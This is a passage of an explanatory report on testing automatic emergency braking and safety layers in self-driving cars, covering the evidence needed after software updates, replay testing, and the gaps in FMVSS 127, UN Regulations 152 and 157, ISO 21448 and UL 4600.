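Suppose the developers update the software after 200,000 of the planned 300,000 km. The new version will have driven only 100,000 km by the end of the test. If it makes no false hard brakes in that distance, the developers can conclude only that its rate of false hard brakes is below three per 100,000 km. The first 200,000 km are still relevant if the change was small, but the developers can't use the formula to work out how relevant.

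Replay can recover some of the lost evidence. The developers run the old and new versions on all the earlier recordings and examine every veto on which the two versions differ. If they differ on only a few and the new version is right each time, it probably performs at least as well in similar traffic. Replay doesn't show how the new version performs in situations missing from the recordings, or how other drivers respond to its overrides.

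A change to the planner can also weaken the evidence, even if the safety layer stays the same. A planner that drives closer to parked cars gives the layer more chances to raise a false alarm. If the two share perception software, retraining it changes the data that the layer receives. Salvi and colleagues expect developers to retrain perception software repeatedly, so they designed a monitor that can keep learning from new data. That keeps the monitor up to date, but it needs testing again every time it learns. The evidence for a small layer with its own sensors and rarely changed code stays valid for longer.

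### What official tests require

The main US test is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers AEB in light vehicles. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary dummy car that it approaches at up to 80 km/h without the driver braking. The car must also avoid adult and child mannequins, at maximum speeds of 50 to 65 km/h depending on the test. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in near-total darkness.

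The standard has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a flat steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 m apart. The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. A car that needlessly braked at 0.24 g for one second, slowing by about 8.5 km/h, would therefore pass.

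Two scenes cannot establish a false-alarm rate per kilometre, and the test conditions leave out some known causes of false alarms. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers describe false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but its tests for cars would not reveal these problems either, because they use a straight path with no overhead structures and allow nothing except the test objects within 7.4 m of it.

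The standard defines AEB as a system that detects "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its collision tests use only dummy cars and mannequins, not unclassified objects. It also does not test AEB on ice, since the track must be dry, the air must be between 0 and 40 °C, and the friction coefficient must be 1.02.

Vehicles from large manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a two-year delay to the mandate in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the delay is still a proposal. The new dates would be September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The proposal would also add procedures to check that a car detects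 an AEB malfunction and warns the driver.

NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than it expected and that manufacturers might be unable to sell cars that fail. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cites tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, while safety advocates call the two-year delay unnecessary. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the agency had estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. A manufacturers' group predicted that the standard would frustrate drivers without really improving safety, and challenged it in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

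FMVSS 127 does not test a self-driving car's planner or its route vetoes. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles but withdrew it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency also proposed new brake rules for cars without pedals, which would measure stopping distance from the point where the driving system sends the electronic brake command. The test would cover the brakes but not the time the safety layer took to decide.

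Outside the United States, UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars. Its track tests use cars, pedestrians and, in later versions, bicycles on a dry surface with good grip. It also requires manufacturers to show that the system doesn't brake when no collision is imminent. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a test with a target that represents a blocked lane, which is closer to testing the response to an unclassified object. The UN's broader draft regulation on automated driving relies largely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

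ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary standards without a fixed set of driving tests. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when no component has failed, such as the Tempe software's inability to predict the pedestrian's path. Developers who follow it should test known hazardous situations and also search for unknown ones. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The editions described here date from 2022 and 2023, and there may be newer ones.

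| Document | Status in late 2026 | Unclassified objects | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Compliance due in 2029; delay to 2031 proposed | No test | No test |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | In force | No set test | No set test |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Blocked-lane target | No set test |
| UN draft on automated driving | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Depends on the safety case | Depends on the ODD and the safety case |
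| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Developer must look for such hazards | Developer must consider it if the ODD allows it |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case must address them | Safety case must address it if the ODD allows it |
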